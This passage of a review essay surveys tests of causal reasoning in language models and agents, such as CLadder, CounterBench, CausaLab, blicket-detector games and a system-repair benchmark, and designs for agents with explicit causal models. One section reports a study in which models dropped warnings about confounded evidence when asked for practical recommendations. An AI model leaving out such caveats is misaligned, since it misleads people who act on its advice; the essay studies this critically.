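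Roy and Parbhoo adapted their procedure from methods for choosing physical experiments, and it makes much more sense for that purpose. If the program could have the hospital assign a drug at random, the results would contain information missing from the records.

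## What tests of current language models and agents show

Researchers test language models' causal understanding mainly by asking written questions that supply all the necessary facts, or by letting a model experiment on an unfamiliar system and checking what it learns. The best models now answer most questions in the best-known written test correctly, but so does a simple program that does no causal reasoning. Experiments reveal more because their designers know the hidden mechanism and can compare it with the model's conclusions.

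### What the written tests ask

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and others released in 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A program generates each question by choosing a causal graph, filling in probabilities and turning the result into a short story. It then computes the answer.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 50 CLadder questions and found one with a wrong answer, five that were ambiguous and two that lacked necessary information. Their paper, *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, shows an error in CLadder's answer key using a question about an invented world. In that world, "zuph" directly affects "wibl" and "uvzi", and wibl directly affects uvzi. Zuph holds in 52% of cases. Uvzi holds in 58% of cases with zuph and 23% of cases without it. The task is to decide whether uvzi is more likely than not. The key gives the answer as yes, but the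 overall probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412, so the correct answer is no.

That question is at the level of association. Other questions are about whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely, or whether a treated person would have fared differently without it.

CounterBench has 1,200 counterfactual questions. In one of them, Blaf causes Ziklo, either Blaf or Ziklo causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Trune has occurred, and the question is whether Lumbo would occur without Ziklo. The answer is yes. Ziklo comes only from Blaf, so Trune can have occurred only if Blaf did. Without Ziklo, Blaf would still cause Trune, which would lead to Lumbo. This reasoning assumes that a cause always produces its effect. Dai and colleagues point out that the question doesn't include this assumption, and that "causes" doesn't usually imply it in ordinary English.

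In Corr2Cause, as in the test that Roy and Parbhoo used, a model gets a list of correlations and independences and must judge whether a causal claim follows. Dai and colleagues score Corr2Cause with *F1*, the harmonic mean of the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right and the share of true claims that it finds. Qwen3-32B scored 34.5 out of 100, and Olmo-3.1-32B scored 33.3.

### A simple classifier that does almost as well

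For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and gave them to a series of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 55.5% correctly, little better than guessing. GPT-5.5 reached 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93.5%, both with a medium amount of reasoning before each answer.

A *random forest*, a simple classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, answered 87% of the questions correctly. It was trained only on surface features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase".

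The classifier succeeds because CLadder's generator leaves patterns in the questions. Many questions about a treatment's effect give the chance of an outcome without the treatment and with it, then ask whether the treatment would increase, or decrease, that chance. Comparing the two numbers and checking which word the question uses almost always gives the right answer. An agent that trusts correlations reasons the same way, and so would withhold the hospital's drug. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does *not*.

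Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models that had probably not been trained on CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, over 80% after 2,000 example questions and over 94% after 16,000. CLadder has circulated online since 2023, so newer commercial models may have trained on it. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

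The next experiment removed information that a causal reasoner should need. Deleting the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This small drop is limited evidence that the models answer without causal reasoning, because the probabilities in a question can partly reveal the missing graph. Deleting the probabilities is a better test, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A few questions can be answered without probabilities. For instance, if two variables only share an effect, neither affects the other, whatever the probabilities are. But these questions make up only 4% of the set, so they would raise the overall score by about two points at most.

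Trivial edits could also make GPT-5.2 answer incorrectly. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost always got it wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. The model probably made these errors because it answered immediately, since it gets 99% of such questions right with a medium amount of reasoning.

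The study shows that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that the newest models lack this ability. When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned before answering, its score rose from 84.4% to 93.5%. The gain was largest on questions about whether two things are correlated, where the score rose from 66% to 93%. These questions require calculations, which take longer than applying a shortcut.

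### Conflicting results on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues tested the same kinds of models on CounterBench to check whether the skill carries over. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both old models by October 2026, scored at the two ends of that range. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model tested, scored 49.3% without reasoning and 52.1% with medium reasoning. All the commercial models came from OpenAI, and the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

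The uniform scores on CounterBench suggest that something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or the unusual meaning of "causes", hid the differences between models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol are 38 points apart on CLadder, and most CounterBench questions seem to need only a few steps of simple logic, so it would be surprising if the two models were really equally bad at them.

Dai and colleagues had obtained much better results in May 2026 with some of the same models. Olmo-3-7B scored 58.2% in their test and 50.4% in the later one, while Olmo-3.1-32B scored 68.3% and 50.4%. The most likely explanation is the one-word prompt, because it gives a model without a reasoning mode no room to work through the steps. The prompt explains less about the models that could reason before answering.

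Dai and colleagues also compared models trained on three sets of causal questions. CDCR reuses questions from CLadder, CauGym follows the design of another benchmark, and UniCo is their own, broader collection.

| CounterBench accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No causal training | 67.6% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| CDCR | 70.4% | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| CauGym | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.2% |
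| UniCo | 73.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% |

UniCo raised the two Qwen models' scores by four to six points but barely raised Olmo's. The best score in the table, 77.1%, came from training on CLadder questions. That score is close to the random forest's, and the same training made Olmo worse on several other causal tests, so CounterBench may share some of CLadder's surface patterns. If so, a score near 80% is as weak evidence about causal reasoning as a score near 50% from a one-word prompt.

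### Questions where correlation gives the wrong answer

Written tests would be better if they separated questions that correlation can answer from those it cannot. Dai and colleagues do this for UniCo, calling a question *causally naive* if a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy gives the correct answer. For example, a question about a drug's effect is naive if nothing confounds the drug and recovery, because comparing treated with untreated patients then gives the true effect. Of the intervention and counterfactual questions they generated at random, 57.9% were naive.

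Qwen3-8B calculated a treatment's average effect correctly in 48.6% of naive questions but only 17.8% of the others. For the effect on people who actually received a treatment, it was correct in 46.5% and 6.0%. Part of the gap may come from arithmetic, since adjusting for a confounder takes more steps. But a model that often treats correlations as effects would be expected to show this pattern.

The same model also answered fewer questions correctly when they were written as stories (19.8%) or computer code (16.1%) than when they were written in symbols (35.4%). Training it on 66,603 UniCo questions raised its average score on UniCo's test set from 25.1% to 53.0%. GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer commercial model without that training, scored 46.1%.

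Language models do not reliably answer causal questions even when they have a complete description of the mechanisms. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) gave models the full code of systems with up to ten variables and asked about interventions and counterfactuals. An answer counted only if every requested variable was right, so guessing rarely helped. GPT-5.5 answered 44.7% of questions correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 60.9% in medical systems. Training raised a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 14.7% to 39.2% on the nonsense systems. The test measures how reliably a model traces effects without running the code, and does not measure whether it can discover them. An agent that could run the code would avoid most of these errors.

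A model may also recognise confounding and still ignore it when giving advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI and tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. In each scenario, two things were correlated, but the evidence did not show that one caused the other.

The models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of responses when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when prompted for practical advice about the same figures. Only one of 200 responses to prompts for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale showed this caution. After a short follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationships, the models went back to declining in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

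Recommending a policy is not always a mistake, because a manager may sometimes have to act on weak evidence. Leaving out the warning is harder to defend, because the models could clearly supply it. This result is a real-world counterpart to the language model that correctly explains the hospital's confounding but ignores it when prescribing. It bears on the third condition of grounded agency, that an agent's choices depend on its causal knowledge.

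### Predicting a crystal without knowing its causes

Written questions hand the model its evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, made agents collect some of it themselves in a simulated laboratory. Each episode runs as follows:

1. A program draws a random causal graph of three to seven variables and an equation for each. The variables are properties of a crystal, such as its temperature and conductivity, and always include its resonance frequency. The agent sees neither the graph nor the equations.
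2. The agent reads some earlier measurements of crystals that follow these equations.
3. It experiments on one crystal by adjusting a property and seeing how the others respond. With six variables, it normally has up to 20 experiments.
4. At each step, it writes down which variables it thinks affect which, and its equation for the frequency.
5. It predicts the frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see.

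Setting a crystal's temperature changes the baseline of that variable, but its usual causes still influence it, so the agent has to separate the effect of its own action from the effects of those causes. The adjustments are therefore not quite interventions in Pearl's sense, which would remove the influence of the usual causes.

Because the graphs are random, the agent can't recall the answer from its training data. Yang and colleagues score the prediction and the recovered graph separately, using an F1 score between 0 and 1 for the graph. On six-variable systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes when it could use only recorded measurements, but its F1 score for the graph was 0.471. When it could also experiment, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80.

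An agent can achieve this high accuracy without knowing how the other properties affect one another, because the mechanism is the same in the first and second crystals. With linear equations and no noise, the frequency of a six-variable crystal depends on at most five weights and a constant, which the agent can solve for using six sufficiently varied measurements.

Suppose a crystal's frequency is 2 × temperature + 3 × conductivity. An agent that knows this formula can predict the frequency of any crystal from its observed temperature and conductivity. But if somebody heats a crystal by one degree, the change in frequency depends on the missing part of the graph, the causal link between temperature and conductivity. The frequency rises by 5 if each degree also raises conductivity by one unit, but by only 2 if conductivity affects temperature instead. CausaLab's final question doesn't test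 this difference, so good regression can be enough to answer it, and the graph score is better evidence of causal knowledge.

An agent can also make wrong predictions when it has identified the causes roughly correctly. When Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations of four-variable systems with quadratic ones, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. The model was still about as good at finding plausible causes, but much worse at finding the numbers in the equation.

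The researchers also gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own. Its accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 90%, yet it recovered the graph less well. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing experiments helps an agent learn the structure. But an experiment contains the same information whoever chose it, so either the model used the results differently or the prepared series was less informative about the graph than about the frequency.

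### Stopping before checking

Failed GPT-5-mini agents finished with a hypothesis that mispredicted measurements they had already collected, while successful agents mostly finished with one that fitted their data. Too few experiments was not the main reason for the model's low accuracy. In the four- and five-variable systems, agents left about half of their experiment budget unused, and raising the budget helped only a little. This was true of both successful and failed runs, so stopping early was not itself the mistake.

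Yang and colleagues therefore added a step in which the agent checks its hypothesis against all its data before answering. Accuracy on the four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%, probably for GPT-5-mini, since the starting figure matches that model's. With 50 systems and one run on each, the gain is about six more correct predictions, which is encouraging but could partly be luck.

The results also get worse as the number of variables grows. With seven variables, GPT-5.2's accuracy in the main tests fell to 64%, and its graphs contained nearly five errors on average, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. Real laboratories have many more variables. On the other hand, all the models were at least several months old when the study appeared in May 2026, and the agents lacked some of the tools, such as statistical software, that a scientist would normally use for this kind of problem.

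### Finding what switches on a machine

Since 2000, developmental psychologists have studied how children learn causes with a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The machine needs either just one blicket (an *any-one* rule) or all of them at once (an *all-needed* rule). The player tries objects, watches the machine, and then names the blickets and the rule.

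Adults tend to assume that any one cause is enough to produce an effect, even in cases where young children work out that all the causes are needed together. Language models seem to share this bias. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by GX-Chen and others, models reliably inferred the rule when any one cause was enough but failed when all were needed.

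All-needed rules are also harder to establish. If object A switches the machine on by itself, the player knows at once that A is a blicket. If A and B switch it on together, the cause could be A, B or the combination, and the player needs more tests to find out which.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared adults with six language models on a version with four objects, two of which were blickets. Each test has only two outcomes, so it can at best halve the 32 possible combinations of blickets and rule, and even a perfect player may need five tests. The table shows how often each player named both the right objects and the right rule.

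| | All-needed rule | Any-one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every model did worse on the all-needed rule, but the gap was small for GPT-5, which did better than the average adult on both rules. GPT-5 used an average of 10.4 tests in the all-needed games it solved, and adults used 11.2 in those they solved. Samiei and colleagues define the "top" humans as participants who made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them. They emphasise that even strong models remained below this group.

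The study also had some adults learn from tests they did not control. Under the all-needed rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded. The models always ran their own tests, so the study does not show whether they benefit from doing so as people do.

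### When the rule changes

The fourth condition of grounded agency requires an agent to adapt when a mechanism changes. Alderete and colleagues at Amigo AI tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the machine's rule during the game. The model always solved the ordinary versions of the game, with either kind of rule. Its instructions named the two possible rules in advance, which may have helped it avoid the usual bias.

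In the new version, objects A and B together switch the machine on at first, but the rule changes without notice after a certain number of successes. Counting only games where the plain model saw at least one result under the new rule, it answered correctly in 79 of 81 games when object C alone was enough, and in 22 of 30 when C, D and E were all required. In all eight failures under the three-object rule, it named all five objects, so it had noticed the change but had not isolated the cause.

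The researchers then added *scaffolding*, meaning software around the model that guides its work. They started with a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the hypotheses and verify the answer. With this plan, the model succeeded in 31 of 33 games (93.9%). They then added a monitor, run by the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, that looked for signs of a change and alerted the agent. With both, the model succeeded in 41 of 43 games (95.3%).

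These percentages leave out games in which the agent answered just as the rule changed, before seeing any result under the new one. The researchers adopted this measure after earlier runs had exposed the problem. The exclusion is reasonable, because an agent can't respond to a change it has no evidence of, but it obscures a drawback of the plan, which led the model to answer at that moment more often. As a result, when all 50 games are counted, the model with the plan was right in 34 and the plain model in 35. With both the plan and the monitor, the model was right in 45.

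The monitor's designers also knew that rules might change and wrote an alert for that case, so the agent did not have to discover this possibility itself. When the machine instead responded to the right objects only 70% of the time, another alert often detected the randomness, but all versions of the agent still scored between 73% and 77%. Scaffolding can thus make an agent more methodical without giving it a general ability to revise its ideas about how a system works.

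### Repairing a system with misleading records

The blicket machine has a handful of objects and gives clear results. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a task much closer to the hospital's problem. An agent has to repair a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, after something has reduced its output.

The agent can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. Some controls act on the cause of the problem, some only relieve its symptoms, and others do harm or nothing. The names sound realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on background knowledge. It can run 15 experiments, each providing data on 400 units, and analyse the data with code. It then recommends a repair and explains what was wrong.

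Chen and colleagues compare the recommended repair with the best one their own search finds:

benefit = (output with the agent's repair − output with no repair) / (output with the best repair − output with no repair).

A repair passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. For example, if output has fallen to 60 and the best repair would restore it to 100, the agent's repair must raise it to at least 96. The researchers measure the true output, which the agent never sees directly. They accept the agent's work only if its causal explanation also passes a separate check.

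By this standard, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models succeeded in fewer than 4%. The next table shows only whether the repair worked, for each of the nine kinds of problem.

| Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
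| One control improves the reading but not the true output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The right dose lies within a limited range | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| The records cover only a selected part of the cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
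| Two independent causes both need a repair | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The hospital's drug is an example of a correlation that points in the wrong direction. An agent that followed the records would move the control the wrong way every time, so a success rate of 56% is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can use experiments to overcome a misleading correlation, though far from reliably. The two GPT models were tested on only six systems of each kind, with three runs on each, so small differences in their columns mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 60 systems of each kind.

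Agents sometimes repaired a system without correctly explaining the problem. Averaged over the nine kinds of problem, GPT-6 Astra's repairs worked in 53% of systems, and it passed both checks in about 43%. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired about 36% and passed both checks in 17%. Agents in CausaLab could predict well with a poor causal graph, and here they could sometimes also act well with a poor account of the causes. Trying a control and seeing an improvement can be enough to find a working repair.

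### Gathering evidence and acting on it

An agent can fail at such a task by collecting the wrong evidence or by ignoring the right evidence, so Chen and colleagues traced each investigation to find out which happened. Most open-weight models went through more than half of the systems without separately testing any control that actually acted on the cause. The strongest models tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Agents that had tried a working repair almost always recommended it.

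This is fairly direct evidence that agents act on the causal evidence they gather, at least when that evidence is a visible success. Their main weakness is deciding what to try. Record-keeping also matters for some models, because agents can use earlier results in later turns only by consulting their own notes or analysing the stored data again.

A companion test supports this interpretation. Its questions specify the causal relationship or decision at issue, so the agent has less to work out before it collects data. With the most structured of three agent designs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 94% of the main questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90%. Gemini could handle a well-defined causal question, although it almost never repaired a failing system. General ability does not fully explain the ranking, because GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored 41% with the same design and 77%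 with its best one.

In the repair task, strong agents, including newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, sometimes find the right control but not the right dose. This failure resembles the early stopping in CausaLab, but the reasons may differ. CausaLab's agents had experiments left, and comparing an agent's final hypothesis with its own data showed that the two conflicted. An agent in the repair task has only 15 experiments for about 25 controls, so it may miss the right dose because it runs out of experiments, not because it stops too soon.

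Repeating the CausaLab experiment with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without the checking step, would show whether newer models still commit to explanations that contradict their own measurements.

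## Agents built with explicit causal models

The agents in those tests kept their causal knowledge in their weights or in notes to themselves. An agent can instead have a separate causal model and compute its plans from it. This design makes it much easier to meet the third condition of grounded agency, that choices depend on the representation. Engineers can supply the model, or the agent can learn it.

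Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a delivery rover that was trained in temperate cities and then moved to a place with different friction and visibility. A conventional planner can't identify which mechanism has changed, but one with a causal model can revise a single mechanism, such as the link between braking and stopping, and keep the rest.

### From a guess to a plan

An agent that learns its own causal model goes through a loop:

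1. Choose the variables.
2. Propose causal graphs that fit the observations so far.
3. Intervene where those graphs predict different results.
4. Update the probability of each graph.
5. Plan with the model, and return to an earlier step if the results are not as predicted.

The coffee example from the start shows how the middle steps work. Three graphs fit the records equally well: the chain, the fork, and a reverse chain in which headaches cause poor sleep and poor sleep leads people to drink coffee. The agent could wake a random group of people throughout the night so that they all sleep badly.

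| | Drink coffee | Have a headache |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 50% | 35% |
| Chain: coffee → poor sleep → headache | 50% | 60% |
| Fork: coffee ← poor sleep → headache | 80% | 60% |
| Reverse chain: headache → poor sleep → coffee | 80% | 35% |

Each graph predicts a different pair of results, so this one intervention can distinguish all three. Each person who drinks coffee multiplies the odds of the fork over the chain by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each person who doesn't multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the two graphs start out equally likely and eight of ten people drink coffee, the odds are 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9 to 1 for the fork, a probability of 87%. The agent can then plan to prevent headaches by improving people's sleep rather than changing whether they drink coffee.

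Giving people headaches could not separate the chain from the fork, because it would change neither sleep nor coffee under either one. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that a set of interventions is sufficient to identify the graph if, for every arrow, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow joins. Setting sleep meets this condition for both arrows.

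One agent with an explicit causal model receives a "curiosity" reward for reaching states where it is unsure which arrows exist in its causal graph. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 is worth 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 is worth about 0.47. The agent also learns several graphs and when each applies, because an action's effect can depend on the situation. For example, pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked. In a simulated environment with two noisy variables, testing arrows by intervention raised the accuracy of the agent's predictions in unfamiliar states from 48% to 63% when the underlying structure was a fork, but only from 50% to 52% when it was a chain. All four accuracy figures varied widely.

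Agents with explicit causal models can plan forwards from possible actions or backwards from a goal. The controller in *CausalNav* (2026) simulates eight steps for each possible first action. It tries taking the action once, repeating it for half the steps, and repeating it for all of them, then scores how far each prediction is from the objective. *CausGround* (2026) describes a system that reasons backwards from the goal to find which actions would achieve it and what those actions require. The system then gives the resulting graph to a planning model whose weights stay fixed.

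### Whether a language model should propose the graph

The agent needs candidate graphs before it can test them, and a language model can produce them with little effort. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and others asked language models which of two named variables causes the other. Other researchers have used such answers as starting probabilities for a statistical method. The argument for this is that text can supply background knowledge that records lack, such as the fact that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

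Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, argue that language models should help with causal discovery but never supply a causal graph's arrows, starting probabilities or constraints. They worry that nobody could tell afterwards whether an arrow came from the data, a common belief in the training text, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination. On their platform, a language model can inspect data, explain methods and run the established algorithm a user selects, but the algorithm produces the graph.

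One example uses a personality questionnaire with 50 items and nearly 20,000 complete responses. The algorithm infers hidden variables behind the answers. An assistant trying to be helpful could easily spoil the result by adjusting a threshold until the graph matched the five personality traits that psychologists expect. The platform may point out that a cluster of answers resembles conscientiousness, but only as a hypothesis for an expert to review.

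A wrong suggestion does less harm if the agent can experiment. Suppose a language model's suggestion leads the agent to start with odds of 9 to 1 for the chain over the fork, when the fork is correct. After ten people in the sleep experiment, eight of whom drink coffee, the odds still slightly favour the chain. After twenty people, sixteen of whom drink coffee, they favour the fork by about 5 to 1. Because of the wrong suggestion, the agent needs roughly ten extra participants. If the agent has only records, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many it collects, because both graphs predict the same records.

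Zheng and colleagues are mainly concerned with observational data, where their caution is most justified. They also let a domain expert approve an assumption an agent suggests, so the two sides disagree more about who has to vouch for the knowledge than about whether it is useful. For an agent that can run experiments, a language model's guesses seem a reasonable starting point, provided it doesn't count them as results, as Roy and Parbhoo's method does.

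### Finding the variables in raw input

The variables in the coffee example were already named, but a robot starts with raw data such as pixels. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover the causal variables from such data. The main difficulty is *identifiability*, or whether the data determine those variables.

Suppose a camera films a block whose horizontal position x and vertical position y vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. The diagonal coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 are also independent, follow the same bell curve and contain the same information. A network that describes the pictures using u and v therefore fits them exactly as well as one that uses x and y, no matter how many pictures there are. But if a robot arm pushes the block to the right, x changes and y doesn't, while u and v both change. Many methods rely on interventions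 like this, which can help identify the useful variables.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes the full process of getting from pixels to plans, using the example of a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. The robot first has to infer the objects and their properties, then relations such as the red block leaning on the blue one, then a causal graph over all of these, and finally what its actions do. Each stage leaves some ambiguity. The data may not determine which internal slot holds which block, and passive data determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence. Hidden confounders can also distort the robot's predictions about the effects of its actions, unless it chose those actions at random.

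Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the robot swaps the slots for the two blocks everywhere, it behaves exactly as before. But if it swaps them in its perception and not in its model of actions, it will try to push the red block and move the blue one. Kori and Russo conclude that guarantees for the separate stages together guarantee something about the robot's choices only if all the stages use the same relabelling. They offer a framework, not an algorithm, and assume the model has access to all the relevant common causes.

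Existing methods have performed poorly on real data. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tested these methods on data from a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. Five settings control the system: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. Ordinary supervised learning could recover all five from the pictures, so the pictures contained the necessary information.

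None of the three methods tested recovered the settings consistently. The first, which learns from interventions, scored 0.89 out of 1 on simulated pictures without noise but only 0.29 on real ones, and it produced very different graphs across five runs. The second mostly found the light's colours but missed the filter angles, even when it had data from a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly. The third failed on both real and simulated data. All three methods are a few years old, and newer ones may do better. But the tunnel was chosen to be easy, and a kitchen would be much harder.

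### Causal structure over the right and wrong variables

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) measures how getting the variables right or wrong affects an agent. A planner simulates each available action three steps ahead, rejects those that look unsafe and does nothing if none remain. The simulated worlds have 10 or 20 variables with known mechanisms. In the table, a score of 0 means as few safety violations as a planner with the true mechanisms, and 1 means as many as a planner that assumes its actions change nothing.

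| Planner's model | 10 variables, sets one | 10 variables, sets two | 20 variables, sets one | 20 variables, sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, over the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model helped most clearly when the agent set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The model stores one mechanism per variable, so it can combine what it learned about each. Its advantage in the first column is too small to distinguish from noise.

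With learned variables, the same design did worse than models with no causal structure. The agent applied an action on the third variable, for example, to the third number in its internal description, but nothing in training had made the two correspond. Much of the error disappeared when the models were given information about which observed variables an action sets. The unstructured models in the table also had this information.

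Madapathi's simulated worlds have the same mathematical form as the causal model, which gives that model an advantage. The paper also withdraws an earlier version's claim that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold. In those experiments, the model had learned a graph with no arrows. The true graph had eight, so the graph error of 8, which had looked like a good result, meant that the model had missed every arrow.

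### Language agents with a true graph, a discovered graph and none

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), released in October 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, compares language agents on household tasks in a text-based game, ALFWorld, and on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Some agents had no world model, some had a *sequence model*, which predicts what comes next from past records, and some had the true causal graph. Song and Cai's own method, Causal Compose, discovers a causal graph by recording which changes in one part of a system repeatedly follow actions in another.

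| Tasks completed | No world model | Sequence model | True graph | Causal Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 41.8% | 37.3% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Shop | 38.1% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Airline | 18.2% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 39.1% |

A discovered graph is unlikely to be better than the true one, but Causal Compose does more than supply a graph. It uses the graph to predict an action's consequences and can withhold an action whose prerequisites are missing. On ALFWorld, an agent given only the true graph completed one more of the 134 tasks than an agent with no world model.

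Other tests measured the graph's effect more directly. On software tool-calling tasks, agents succeeded 3.6% of the time with the sequence model, 4.6% with a discovered graph and 5.7% with the true one. In a customer service test, agents completed 45% of tasks with either the discovered or the true graph. When the prompt also highlighted the current goal, completion rose to 60% with the discovered graph and 75% with the true one, although the graphs had not changed. Evidently, an agent can be given a correct graph and make little use of it.

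The samples may be very small. Several of the shop figures, including the true graph's, are exact multiples of 1/21. If there were 21 tasks, the true graph's lead over no world model was three tasks. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

They also used a simulation to test when causal structure stops helping, and found that its benefit depends on hidden confounding. For example, a shop's staff might update a payment only after the customer phones to confirm the order, and the same call might start the shipment. An agent that learned from the records would expect its own payment update to trigger a shipment. Without hidden confounding, the sequence model's squared error was 0.043, hardly more than the causal model's 0.040. At the strongest level of confounding, the sequence model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's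 did not change.

The gain also shrinks if the agent can see something that reveals the hidden factor, such as a log of phone calls. In a separate simulation, a stronger clue of this kind cut the causal model's advantage from 0.254 to 0.132.

Causal Compose comes with a proof that it will find every true link given enough interventions. But the rule in the proof keeps a link after a single apparent response, so the proof doesn't rule out false links.

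### Random actions and the graph they reveal

A causal graph with false links can do more harm than no graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) reports this result for tasks in which several agents had to coordinate, such as opening two doors in order or passing each other in a narrow corridor. The researchers trained world models on recordings of expert agents and made a chosen share of the experts' actions random. An algorithm inferred a causal graph from the recordings, and some of the models used it to weight their inputs.

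Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs predicted more accurately when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. This link disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues compared models trained with the same share of random actions. The share of random actions was a confounder, because increasing it improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the models could observe everything, one without a graph did just as well as those with one.

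The graph did help when agents could see only part of their surroundings and when the layout changed. Predictions were worse with a deliberately corrupted graph than with no graph, and the damage was greater for models trained on more random actions.

The study also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of variables. In one test, a door opened three steps after an agent operated it. The algorithm never found this mechanism when it looked back fewer than three steps, and found about 60% of the true links when it looked back far enough. Removing raw distance-sensor readings from the models' inputs reduced one kind of error by a factor of up to 157.

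Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ), where N is the number of samples, σ the share of random actions and n the number of agents. If half of all actions are random, four agents need four times as many samples as two to keep the same error limit. They also advise against adding random actions to real machines without a separate safety layer.

### How fast a causal model adapts

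Another possible benefit is faster adaptation. In 2020 Yoshua Bengio and others conjectured that the correct causal model would adapt to a change faster than any other model, because it has fewer mechanisms to relearn. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on a cause X and an effect Y, each with K possible values. The causal model stores the probabilities of X, and of Y for each value of X, while the reversed model swaps X and Y. Both models fit the original data perfectly.

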